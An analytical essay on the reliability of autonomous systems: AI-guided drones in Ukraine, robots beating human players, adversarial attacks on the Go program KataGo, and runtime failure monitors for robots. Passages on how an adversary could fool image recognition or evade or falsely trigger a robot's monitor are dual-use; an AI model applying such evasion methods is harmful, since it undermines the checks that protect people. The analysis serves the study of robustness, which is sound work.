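The best-known figures for AI-guided drones come from an estimate and a forecast by one official, Makarchuk. In July 2024, he told Reuters that most FPV units were hitting their targets with 30 to 50 per cent of their drones, and that the rate for new pilots could be as low as 10 per cent. He predicted that drones with AI guidance could reach about 80 per cent. Reuters did not report a counting method for any of these figures.

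Eight months later, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reported similar figures as a result rather than a forecast. It put the success rate at around 10 to 20 per cent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 per cent with it. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the paper and once advised the Ukrainian government, drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Interviews are a good way to learn what users believe, but they don't measure success rates as a trial would.

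The two sets of figures have different baselines. Makarchuk's typical unit would improve by a factor of 1.6 to 2.7 if it reached 80 per cent. CSIS started near his figure for beginners, which makes the improvement look much larger. Beginners may well gain the most, since CSIS also reports that soldiers can learn to use autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. An army with many experienced pilots would then gain less than CSIS's headline figure.

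A reported hit rate also depends on what counts as a hit and which drones count as attempts. CSIS notes that users of these systems expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than on an exact point. Suppose an army launches 100 drones and loses 40 to faults, weather or jamming before their pilots see a target. The software locks on for the other 60, and 48 of them hit. The manufacturer can truthfully report a hit rate of 80 per cent, although only 48 per cent of the drones launched hit a target.

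The figures come from people who benefit from them. Brave1 exists to promote defence companies, manufacturers want orders, and Ukraine needs its allies to believe that their money is well spent. The CSIS claim that an AI-guided attack often takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine is not separate evidence, because hit rates of 75 and 12 per cent already imply about 1.3 and eight drones per hit.

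Independent estimates for piloted drones roughly agree with the official ones. In *Ukraine’s Cheap Drones Are Decimating Russia’s Tanks* (2024), Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute put their overall accuracy below 50 per cent. In *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025), Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence think tank, reported that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets.

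The clearest count comes from *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025), by a volunteer who served for six months on an FPV drone team. He reported that 43 per cent of his team's flights hit the intended target and exploded properly. The figure fell to between 20 and 30 per cent when he included missions that the team had to decline because of weather, faults or interference. One team's records cannot represent a whole army, but he stated what he counted, so readers can see how much the rate depends on whether declined missions are included.

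No comparable independent count of AI-guided drones seems to be public, so the 80 per cent in Makarchuk's claim has very little support, though the lower half of the claim has reasonable support. Large attacks on fixed targets are easier to check. After drones hidden in lorries attacked Russian air bases in June 2025, Ukraine claimed hits on 41 aircraft and said that drones that lost their signal had used AI to continue along planned routes. US officials estimated that as many as 20 aircraft were hit and about 10 of them destroyed.

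Percentages reported in this field measure different things. A caption in a UNITED24 Media article lists success rates "as high as 95%" for AI-assisted interceptor drones, which is a best-case figure. In June 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry said that a company had automated 95% of an interceptor's attack sequence, but an interceptor with that much automation could have almost any hit rate.

### How far autonomy had spread by late 2026

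In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about half a per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. By August 2026, many Ukrainian drones could lock on to a target and finish an attack after losing contact with their operators. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard called the state of the technology "task-level autonomy", such as tracking, assisted navigation and terminal guidance.

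Claims that go beyond this are rarer and harder to verify. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* cites a 2025 Wall Street Journal report that three drones flew towards a Russian position and coordinated with each other when to strike. Coordinating the timing of a strike requires much less autonomy than choosing whom to attack.

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, told New Scientist that in 2024 ten quadcopters flew to an area near Bakhmut with no connection to an operator and attacked whatever they recognised. Pilots who later flew over the area found that the drones had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. UNITED24 Media calls his statements the only evidence for the event. If each hit took one drone, about three of the ten succeeded, although nobody has said how many targets were there.

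Ukraine has tested self-targeting drones against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea, its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov told the New York Times. In a forecast about its own market, the Ukrainian manufacturer Frontline Robotics expects robots to carry out almost autonomous combat operations within a year.

### What the Zaporizhzhia debris can establish

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), published in the New York Times, reported that Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators believed no pilot had guided the drone. They thought people had programmed it to fly to that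 petrol station, where its software would choose the exact target, most likely propane tanks.

The evidence that nobody was steering the drones is fairly strong. They had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the group of about six emitted radio signals. This does not show that they could choose targets, because a drone can also fly a programmed route without an antenna (*Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, Rzeczpospolita).

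That part of the case depends on a small Nvidia computer called the Jetson Orin. Ukrainian officials say it was unencrypted and contained terrain images for navigation, along with code indicating which kinds of object the drone was trained to recognise and attack. The computer's presence alone would prove little, since Nvidia sells it to students and start-ups for a few hundred dollars and it can also run navigation software.

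The description of the code comes from the Ukrainian side, and outsiders have confirmed much less. Reporters saw two other, unexploded drones and photographed the computers inside, and Nvidia confirmed which model they were. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

Even a full copy of the code would show only what the drone could do. To establish what it did on 6 July, investigators would need a record from the flight, such as a log of the software identifying a tank and turning towards it. The published accounts describe no such record. The drone did not reach the tanks. It failed to clear an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The immediate cause of the deaths was therefore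 a navigation failure, whether or not the software had already picked a target.

Bondar told the New York Times that this would be the first documented case of a self-targeting Russian drone killing civilians, and Rzeczpospolita's account adds the condition that the findings hold up. By October, some reports had dropped the condition. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), an interview with a director of The Fourth Law, which sells guidance modules, states in its introduction that analysis of the debris showed the drone choosing its own target. The debris supports only the narrower conclusion that the drone probably flew without a pilot and probably carried software that could select a target. It is unknown whether the software had selected one before the crash.

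A US defence directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Zaporizhzhia drone would meet this definition if the Ukrainian account of its code is right, even though people chose the petrol station. An FPV drone with target lock would not, because a person selects the target.

### Decoys and camouflage

Decoys worked in this war long before software chose any targets. In August 2022, the Washington Post reported that Ukraine had built wooden copies of its American HIMARS rocket launchers. Russian drone crews mistook them for real ones, and Russia fired at least ten cruise missiles at them, according to Ukrainian officials. Russia has also used decoys against air defences. The Associated Press reported in November 2024 that more than half of the drones Russia was sending at Ukraine were unarmed decoys.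 Defenders who respond to every drone therefore spend most of their effort on decoys, as in the earlier calculation about decoy vehicles.

Computer vision software can fail to recognise objects that a person would identify easily. Russia laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers, and in 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models had difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings. Moore gave no failure rates, so it is unclear how much protection the tyres provided.

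According to CSIS, AI can counter decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but AI systems also struggle to track camouflaged targets. Both can be true because a model trained on many pictures of wooden decoy launchers may spot details that a tired soldier misses, but may fail on the first launcher hidden in a new way. CSIS accordingly says that these models need a continuous supply of recent battlefield data.

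Decoys also no longer have to fool a person when software chooses the target. With target lock, the pilot still chooses, and could notice that a wooden launcher has no tracks in the mud behind it. A self-targeting drone has no pilot to notice this, so the decoy works if the software misclassifies it as a real launcher.

Both sides adjust quickly. CSIS reports that an opponent can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, and that Ukrainian companies encrypt their software to slow this down. They also favour small models that they can retrain on small sets of images. In Zaporizhzhia, Russia began testing AI-guided Molniya drones in May 2026. By August, the city's defences included about 240 miles of netting, which can stop a drone whatever software it runs. Workers had also propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, but there is no public evidence yet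 of whether the sheets help.

### Ground robots and unmanned boats

Ground robots have a harder task than drones because they must cross mud, ditches and rubble, and because hills and buildings block their radio signals. Russia sent its Uran-9, a robot vehicle with a cannon and missiles, to Syria in 2018. A Russian military research institute later reported that operators had lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. They could control it from only a few hundred metres away, instead of the expected several kilometres.

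In Ukraine, ground robots also have to survive enemy drones. In spring 2024, Russia used small tracked robots with grenade launchers near the village of Berdychi, and Ukrainian drones destroyed at least two of them. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones but no infantry. The robots cleared mines and fired machine guns, and the attack destroyed the positions.

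CSIS calls the Lyptsi assault the first fully unmanned operation, but people controlled the robots remotely throughout. It reports that the "surviving" robots returned to Ukrainian lines but not how many failed to return, so readers can't calculate a loss rate. The operation is good evidence that robots can replace soldiers in an assault, but the remote control means it provides little evidence about autonomy. In early 2025, CSIS found that Ukrainian companies had done little practical work on autonomous navigation for ground vehicles.

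Unmanned boats have had trouble even without an enemy. In August 2025, Reuters journalists reported that an autonomous boat had stalled during US Navy trials off California the month before. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat from another manufacturer hit its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. In a test some weeks earlier, an autonomous boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it. The captain was thrown into the sea and rescued.

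The journalists' sources blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own control systems and autonomy software from other companies. Trials are meant to find such faults, so two accidents do not show that the boats are useless. But nobody was jamming or shooting at them, and an opponent would add to these problems. Ukraine's sea drones have sunk Russian warships, mostly under remote human control.

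### Does war starve AI of data?

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay offer a general explanation for such results in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They treat AI as an inexpensive way to make predictions, for example that a shape in an image is a tank. A prediction helps with a decision only when combined with good data and with judgment, meaning the ability to decide what matters and which errors are worse. War undermines both because armies have little data that resembles the next battle, opponents hide and deceive, and commanders pursue several aims that may conflict.

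Goldfarb and Lindsay sort tasks by whether the data is good and the aim is clear. When both are true, a machine can decide by itself. When the data is good but the aim is disputed, people and machines should work together, and when the data is poor and the aim is disputed, people should decide. Automating a task with a clear aim but poor data, which they call premature automation, is dangerous because the machine will act with high confidence on wrong predictions. They conclude that AI makes people more important in war, and that opponents will attack the data and judgment that the machines depend on.

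The central claim of Arthur Holland Michel's report for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, is that conflict environments are "harsh, dynamic and adversarial" and will always vary more than the data used to build and check a system (quoted in Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*). In a company's 2020 demonstration, software that could supposedly tell military from civilian vehicles marked a man in a car park and a tree as identical targets, even though nobody had tried to deceive it.

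Holland Michel is mainly concerned about errors that testing never revealed. Soldiers can watch for a camera error found in tests, such as confusing trees with people, but they have no reason to doubt an infrared sensor that mistakes a row of radiators for a group of people for the first time in battle. Errors can also spread from one system to later decisions. For example, soldiers may fire on an area because a reconnaissance drone wrongly reported that it was empty of civilians, without time to check how the drone produced that report.

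In an essay for IEEE Spectrum, the philosopher David Danks argues that we should expect enemies to try to deceive military robots, because armies most want to send robots where soldiers face the greatest danger, which is often where the enemy has the most control over the surroundings. He recommends keeping people involved, since altered pixels will not make a person mistake a turtle for a rifle, but he accepts that people cannot check everything when software filters huge amounts of surveillance data.

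War also produces training data that few companies could collect in peacetime. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that Ukraine has retrained publicly available models on its own recordings from the front. This weakens the claim that armies lack examples to train on. It does less to answer the argument that opponents adapt, because they may have changed their camouflage since the recordings were made.

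Target lock fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's scheme rather well. The aim is clear because a person has just marked the object, and the live picture needs to stay reliable for only a few seconds. Searching a city for propane tanks looks more like premature automation. The aim may be clear to whoever wrote the code, but the software must distinguish propane tanks from everything else in the city, and safe paths from those that end at a wall.

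### When unreliable machines are still worth using

An expendable drone can be useful at a success rate far too low for a taxi service. Suppose an FPV drone costs $500 and hits 20 per cent of the time, so each hit costs $2,500. Adding a guidance module for target lock raises the drone's price to $650, and the module breaks even if it lifts the hit rate to 26 per cent. At 40 per cent, each hit would cost $1,625, and at the advertised 80 per cent, about $810. Target lock could therefore be worth buying even if Makarchuk's forecast was wrong.

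Watling and Reynolds found that most FPV drones miss, but they also estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. Pilots are a priority target for enemy fire, so equipment that lets them work from further back, or train in a day, saves lives as well as money. Automation might also let one person use more drones. The head of Swarmer, a Ukrainian company that sells software for this purpose, told Reuters that human pilots struggle to run operations with more than five drones.

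Armies that use drones still need their other forces. RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’* (2025) argues that relying too heavily on drones is causing Ukraine's forces significant problems, and that Western armies should not do the same. The Australian Army Research Centre observes that drones have created new jobs for pilots, electronic warfare teams and image analysts, and that people still make the decisions about lethal force.

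The cost per hit also leaves out the people a drone hits by mistake. A drone that misses a tank and kills a family counts as a $650 loss, the same as if it had landed in a field. This omission matters more as software takes over more of the flight. An expert interviewed by UNN warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own could develop an error on the way and endanger civilians or its own side's troops.

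## Where do machines already beat human opponents?

Robots have beaten expert human opponents at drone racing and table tennis, and software has done so in simulated air combat. These results are the strongest evidence that a determined opponent will not always defeat a robot, but how much they show depends on what the rules let the human do.

### Drone racing

In 2019, a drone from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands won a $1 million championship for autonomous racing drones but fell far short of beating one of the best human pilots, as Fortune (2019) reported. Three years later, a drone called Swift raced against three human champions in Zurich.

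*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports 25 of these races. Each lap was 75 metres long with seven gates, and the first drone to complete three laps won. The pilots flew drones of the same weight, shape and power as Swift, had a week to practise on the track, and could keep racing after a crash if their drone still flew. Swift won 15 races and set the fastest time, half a second ahead of the best human. If the two sides were evenly matched, Swift would still win at least 15 of the 25 races about one time in five, so the lap times are better evidence. Over hundreds of laps, Swift was faster on average and more consistent than any of the pilots.

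Swift found the gates in its camera images and compared them with a map of the track to work out where it was. A small neural network then chose the movements. The researchers trained the network by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score) in a simulator that they corrected using flights on the real track. Swift reacted within 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for an expert pilot.

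Swift was slower than its opponent in only two of its ten defeats. It hit a gate in four and collided with the opponent's drone in the other four. It couldn't detect that drone, so no feint could have fooled it. But it also couldn't avoid a collision, fly more safely when ahead or take more risks when behind, all of which a human pilot can do.

The Zurich researchers controlled the track and the drones. In April 2025, TU Delft's drone won a contest in Abu Dhabi where the organisers controlled both, a difference TU Delft stressed. Each autonomous drone had a single camera and no outside help finding its position. A race was two laps of a track with 11 gates. The best autonomous drones and the best human pilots then met in a knockout tournament with one heat per round, and TU Delft's drone beat three former world champions in a row.

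However, TU Delft's drone and its human opponent never both finished a heat. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) lists times of 17.18 and 16.59 seconds for the drone in the first two rounds and none for the pilots it faced. Neither the drone nor the pilot has a time in the final. The drone was clearly faster, since the best times of the pilots it beat in the last two rounds were 19.71 and 20.74 seconds, set in other heats. But three heats are too few to show how often it would win, and two other teams' drones failed to finish their quarter-finals and lost to human pilots. TU Delft's drone also could not detect other drones. In a separate race between four autonomous drones, it flew into one of them and came third.

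A human pilot, Minchan Kim, won the next contest in Abu Dhabi, in January 2026. He beat a drone from the local team TII Racing by five heats to four, although the drone had flown the fastest autonomous lap of the championship, according to Bernama. Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* reports that Kim often let the drone take an early lead, flew clean laps and benefited when it crashed. In the deciding heat, the drone clipped a gate and could not recover. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the TII team, said that unfamiliar lighting can affect the camera and that another drone flying nearby can make theirs lose control. A pilot allowed to fly close on purpose might be able to cause that loss of control.

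### Table tennis

Table tennis is a better test than racing of how robots cope with opposition, because players choose every shot to make their opponent miss, while racers mostly contend with the track. In 2024, Google DeepMind's robot played at amateur level, winning 13 of 29 matches against players who ranged from beginners to tournament level (D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan et al., 2024, *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis*).

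Sony's robot Ace is much stronger. In April 2025, it won three of five matches against elite players and lost both matches against professionals, according to Jacobs in *Sony AI builds a table tennis robot that reacts faster than humans*. The matches followed international rules and had licensed umpires. SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros* reports that in December, Ace beat three of four new opponents, including one of two professionals. Sony then improved the robot and tested it against eight more professionals. The table shows the results from Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026).

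| Date (2026) | Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches won by Ace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | Nagao (women's) | 195 | 100% |
| 26 February | Shiomi (women's) | 32 | 75% |
| 4 March | Ono (men's) | 296 | 0% |
| 18 March | Shiomi (women's) | 32 | 100% |
| 18 March | Okano (men's) | 179 | 100% |
| 25 March | Kihara (women's) | 13 | 100% |
| 25 March | Ryuzaki (men's) | 99 | 33% |
| 25 March | Igarashi (men's) | 211 | 50% |
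| 21 April | Hirano (women's) | 5 | 100% |

The results are strong evidence that Ace can beat professionals, although each session had only a few best-of-three matches and the first five sessions had no outside umpires. Miu Hirano, who has won two Olympic silver medals, thought it could rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men, because men with better serves or more power might break through its defence.

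The players could use any legal shot, including disguised ones. A disguised serve works because a human has to guess the spin partly from the server's movements, whereas Ace measures the spin from the ball itself. According to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026), nine ordinary cameras track the ball's position 200 times a second, and three special vision systems measure its spin up to 700 times a second. The robot reacts in about 20 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for an elite player. A ball travelling at 15 metres per second covers 30 centimetres in 20 milliseconds and nearly 3.5 metres, more than the length of the table, in 230.

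Psychological tactics don't work on Ace either. Hirano said that she can attack harder when a human opponent seems discouraged, but that the robot resets after a mistake. Its shots are hard to anticipate because it has no body language that players recognise. Sony's engineers also had it vary its shots among nine combinations of aim and spin to make it less predictable.

But some players have found weaknesses. Rui Takenaka, who has both beaten Ace and lost to it, found that it answered complicated spin with complicated spin but returned a plain "knuckle serve" with a simpler ball that she could attack. She thought this was the key to her win, according to eWeek's *Sony’s Ping-Pong Robot ‘Ace’ Is Beating Elite Human Players*. Peter Dürr, who leads the project, told Jacobs that professionals are very good at finding weaknesses and that Sony is still working on this.

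The professionals had little chance to do so, because they were facing Ace for the first time. Shiomi, the only one with two sessions in the table, did worse in the second. That is mild evidence against the idea that practice quickly exposes a fatal flaw, although Sony may have improved the robot in the three weeks between the sessions.

### Air combat

In August 2020, DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight programs flew simulated F-16 fighters against one another. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then fought an experienced US Air Force F-16 pilot in the simulator and won all five guns-only fights. The pilot could manoeuvre as he liked and changed his tactics as the fights went on, but he could not hide because the program received his exact position throughout. The program also made aggressive head-on attacks at close range, which training rules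 forbid human pilots to make because the aircraft might collide.

Tests with real aircraft followed. The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force modified so that software can fly it. AI programs flew it on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, including mock dogfights in which it came within 2,000 feet of an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots were aboard the X-62A but did not need to take over during the dogfights. Officials declined to say who won, so the flights are evidence that software can fly safely close to a human opponent, but not that it would beat one.

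### What the winners had in common

All these machines had a fixed goal that a computer can score. For example, a computer can check whether a drone passed the gates in order. A driverless taxi, by contrast, has to reach its destination, avoid hurting anyone, obey cones and keep out of the way of fire engines, and sometimes it cannot do all of these at once. Commanders in war also have conflicting aims.

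The machines also performed in places their builders knew well. Sony put Ace's cameras around the court, and TU Delft's drone relied on knowing the shape and position of the gates. Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* reports that this drone had no preloaded map of the course, but Bahnam and colleagues describe software that compares camera images with a map of the gates. Waymo's cars get a similar advantage from their maps until a lane closure makes the maps outdated. On a battlefield, the enemy may control the area and can alter it.

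The physics of a small drone or a ball is simple enough to simulate closely, so the networks could crash or miss millions of times in practice at almost no cost. Real matches then quickly revealed the simulator's errors. When Ace's engineers began playing harder smashes, for instance, they discovered that they had overestimated the air resistance on very fast shots. Engineers can also simulate traffic, but it is much harder to simulate the new tactics a hostile person might invent, with traffic cones for example. In war, engineers may never get feedback, because an army often cannot check what a drone hit after losing contact with it.

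The rules also left the opponents few options. Ace's opponent has to land the ball on Ace's half of the table, and may not cover a camera or grab the robot's arm. In the earlier formula for worst-case risk, the set of situations the opponent can produce is small, and Ace has practised most of them. Traffic law similarly restricts most people on a street, but an attacker can ignore it. In war, almost anything that disables the machine is allowed, and the target can hide behind smoke or a net even in the final seconds of a guided drone's attack.

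### The weakness in KataGo

The board game Go meets all these conditions. The board has 361 points, the rules are exact, and a program can play millions of games against itself. KataGo, a free program that learned this way, is far stronger than any human player. Yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained another program that won most of its games against KataGo.

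The attacking program learned by playing against KataGo repeatedly. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it can no longer be saved. The attacker otherwise plays badly, and ordinary amateurs can beat it because they don't make this mistake.

Longer searches did not remove KataGo's weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that the attacker could win even when KataGo searched up to ten million positions before each move. One of the researchers, a skilled Go player, also learned the attacker's strategy and won convincingly against several superhuman programs without computer help.

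KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions from the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the results:

- Against the version of December 2023, a retrained attacker won 65 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.
- In February 2024, KataGo's main developer added positions from that attack and from a different one that tricks the program into giving away two stones. Another retrained attacker then won 56 per cent of games against the version of May 2024, even though KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

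Both attackers won less often than the original one had against the undefended program, so the defence helped. But both still used a ring of stones, although the second attacker's was larger and more oblong. The researchers also tried defences of their own, including repeated rounds of attack and retraining and a different type of neural network, but newly trained attackers beat these too.

### What carries over to robots

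KataGo's record against strong players didn't reveal the weakness, because they don't normally play in the way that exploits it. Beating champions is likewise weak evidence that a robot has no such flaw. Ace has played a few dozen matches against people who were trying to play good table tennis. A strategy that beats it might look like bad table tennis, and Takenaka's plain serve is a small example.

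However, an attack on a robot is harder to develop and repeat. Anyone can download KataGo and play thousands of games against it, but only Sony can arrange a match with Ace. A Go player can place a stone exactly where the attack requires it, while a table tennis player has to produce the right spin each time, even when tired. Engineers can also give a robot another sensor or let it stop when it is unsure, whereas KataGo has to choose a move from the same board its opponent sees.

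The failed defences of KataGo do not prove that every robot will remain open to attack. Shi and colleagues retrained a walking robot, which then withstood new attackers, but only within limits that nobody enforces on a street.

A more demanding test of Ace would let a professional practise against one unchanged version for a month, with a large prize for finding a way to beat it every time. No such test seems to be public.

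## What makes robots more dependable in open and hostile places?

Ace and the racing drones competed under rules that nobody can impose on a street. The operator of a robot taxi or home robot can compare readings from its sensors, train it on attacks, limit where it works, have people ready to help it, and watch for signs that it is failing. Most of these measures work better against chance problems than against someone trying to make the robot fail.

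### Narrowing the task or the place

An operator can make a robot more dependable without improving it by keeping it out of difficult situations. If a tenth of a delivery robot's trips cause half of its failures, dropping those trips lowers its failure rate per trip by about 44 per cent.

The US company Ultra uses the π0.6 model only to pack online orders at workstations in its customers' warehouses. According to Physical Intelligence (2026), which makes the model, one robot worked a full shift there at 96.4 per cent autonomy. The items vary widely, but the bench and the job stay the same. The figure comes from the companies that sell the system. It measures how little help the robot needed, so it isn't comparable with Helix 2.5's 56 per cent success rate in homes.

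California law narrows the task for driverless lorries. They must keep to specified routes and mostly avoid roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

Restricting a robot to certain places keeps an opponent out only if those places are closed to the public. A locked warehouse is closed, but a robotaxi's service area is open to anyone. An opponent there can also force the car to stop by creating conditions outside its stated limits, for example with a smoke machine. Restricting a robot's tasks still limits the harm an opponent can do, since nobody can trick a robot that only packs boxes into delivering the wrong medicine.

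### Remote assistance

Waymo was one of the companies that refused to tell Senator Markey's office how often people step in. It claimed in its reply that requests for help per mile have fallen and that the cars resolve most of them before an agent answers, but it gave no numbers for either claim.

Ultra's figure implies roughly 17 minutes of help per robot in an eight-hour shift, if a person was helping for the other 3.6 per cent of the time. One person could serve at most about 28 robots, and only by working without breaks while robots were always waiting. Even with ten robots, the helper would already be busy more than a quarter of the times a robot needed help.

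A large shared team copes better with random peaks in calls than a small one. Waymo has about 43 cars for each agent on duty. If 50 of its 70 agents are busy on average and the calls are independent, a car will have to wait less than 1 per cent of the time. During the San Francisco power cut the calls were not independent, and the team fell behind. The California State Assembly reports that emergency dispatchers had to phone Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and that one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

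Remote help can also fail at the same time as the cars. On 31 March 2026, over a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go taxis stopped at once in Wuhan, trapping some passengers for up to two hours, as Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). One passenger sat for nearly two hours in the middle of a ring road while lorries passed on both sides. The car's help line repeatedly cut off his calls, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. A help line is most useful if it still works during a failure of the fleet's main system.

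Transmission delay matters less for remote advice than the Markey report suggests. A message takes about 250 milliseconds to travel between a Waymo car and an agent in the Philippines, but the agent also needs time to understand the scene and respond. If that takes five seconds, a car at 30 miles per hour could travel 67 metres, so it has to stay safe by itself while it waits. Transmission delay matters more for remote driving, and Tesla's staff may take direct control only when the car is stationary.

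A quick answer can also be wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote agent in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?", according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so drivers at the scene made the same mistake.

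A car could treat such an answer as evidence instead of permission. Suppose its software is 90 per cent sure that a school bus is loading children, and that agents answer wrongly 2 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that children are boarding after the agent replies "No" is

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16 per cent

That is far too high to drive past, so the car should wait or get a second opinion.

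If the connection fails, the usual plan is to stop somewhere safe. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless lorries would pull off the freeway if no specialist responded. Waymo's cars also look for a place to pull over when the connection is unstable. An attacker with a jammer might therefore be able to stop these vehicles.

Aurora's lorries do not accept remote steering, so an attacker who broke into the link could not drive one, but Aurora's staff cannot steer a stranded lorry out of danger either. An attacker can also deceive the remote assistant, who may see the same false cone or sign as the vehicle.

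### Monitoring during use

A robot can call for help only if it detects that something is wrong. One approach is to raise an alarm whenever the scene looks unlike the training data. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a Stanford thesis, shows that this confuses unfamiliar situations with failures. In one simulated test, two robots had to close boxes of unfamiliar sizes and succeeded 41 per cent of the time. Three detectors that relied on familiarity raised a false alarm in every successful run.

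Agia's system, Sentinel, monitors the robot's behaviour instead. Suppose a robot predicts its next 16 movements, carries out eight, and then predicts another 16. The last eight movements in the old prediction cover the same moments as the first eight in the new one. The two sets should largely agree when the robot is working normally, but they will not if it switches between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right.

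One disagreement could be chance, because these models choose among several reasonable movements at random. Sentinel therefore samples many predictions each time, measures the statistical distance D between the old set and the new one, and adds up the distances during the run:

score = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ

It raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold that 95 per cent of earlier successful runs stayed below.

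This method misses failures in which a robot consistently does the wrong thing, such as putting an object in the wrong place. A vision-language model therefore also checks whether the robot is making progress, using a video of the run, a description of the task and the time limit. In simulated tests where most failures were of this kind, the consistency check alone caught 44 per cent of them, and the two monitors together caught 93 per cent.

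Agia also tested the monitors on a real robot that had to push a chair, using ten failed runs and ten successful ones.

| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms | Average time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency check | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 seconds |
| Video check (GPT-4o) | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 seconds |
| Both | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 seconds |

These results are promising, but a monitor that misses a quarter of all failures would still catch all ten about 6 per cent of the time. The threshold also came from only ten successful runs. A new successful run has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring higher than all ten, so ten runs cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below about 9 per cent. Agia does not guarantee that Sentinel will catch a failure. Sentinel also detects failures as they happen instead of predicting them, and ten seconds may be too late for a falling glass, though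 soon enough for a badly placed chair.

False alarms become a bigger problem as robots improve. Suppose a monitor catches every failure and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of successful runs. About 89 per cent of alarms are real if the robot fails 44 per cent of the time, but only about 34 per cent are real if it fails 5 per cent of the time. A company would then need a better monitor just to keep its remote staff from spending most of their time on false alarms.

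Agia varied the size and position of objects but did not test the monitors against an attacker. If a printed patch made the robot reach steadily for the wrong object, its successive predictions could still agree, so a monitor that compares them might miss the error. A misleading sign might also cause the video check to give the wrong result, and an attacker could trigger alarms on purpose. Monitoring should still catch clumsy attacks that make the robot move erratically.

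### Where should a robot stop?

A monitor also needs a safe fallback state for the robot to enter when it cannot continue safely. For cars, regulators call this a "minimal risk condition", and it usually means stopping. Stopping works well on a quiet street. In Wuhan, however, the suspected fault triggered safety stops that left some passengers on an expressway, and there were minor collisions, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

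On 7 January 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove onto light-rail tracks and stopped as a train approached. The passenger got out, and the car then continued along the tracks near another train. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1541* lists no collision or injury.

Whether a stopped car should stay or move depends on where it is. Suppose a car stopped in a freeway lane has a 1 in 1,000 chance per minute of being hit. Over half an hour, the risk is about 3 per cent, so creeping to the shoulder is much safer even if it carries a 0.2 per cent risk of a collision. On a quiet street where the chance of being hit is one in a million per minute, the car should stay put. Waymo's US incident team can prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder at two miles per hour, but by February 2026 nobody had used this tool outside training.

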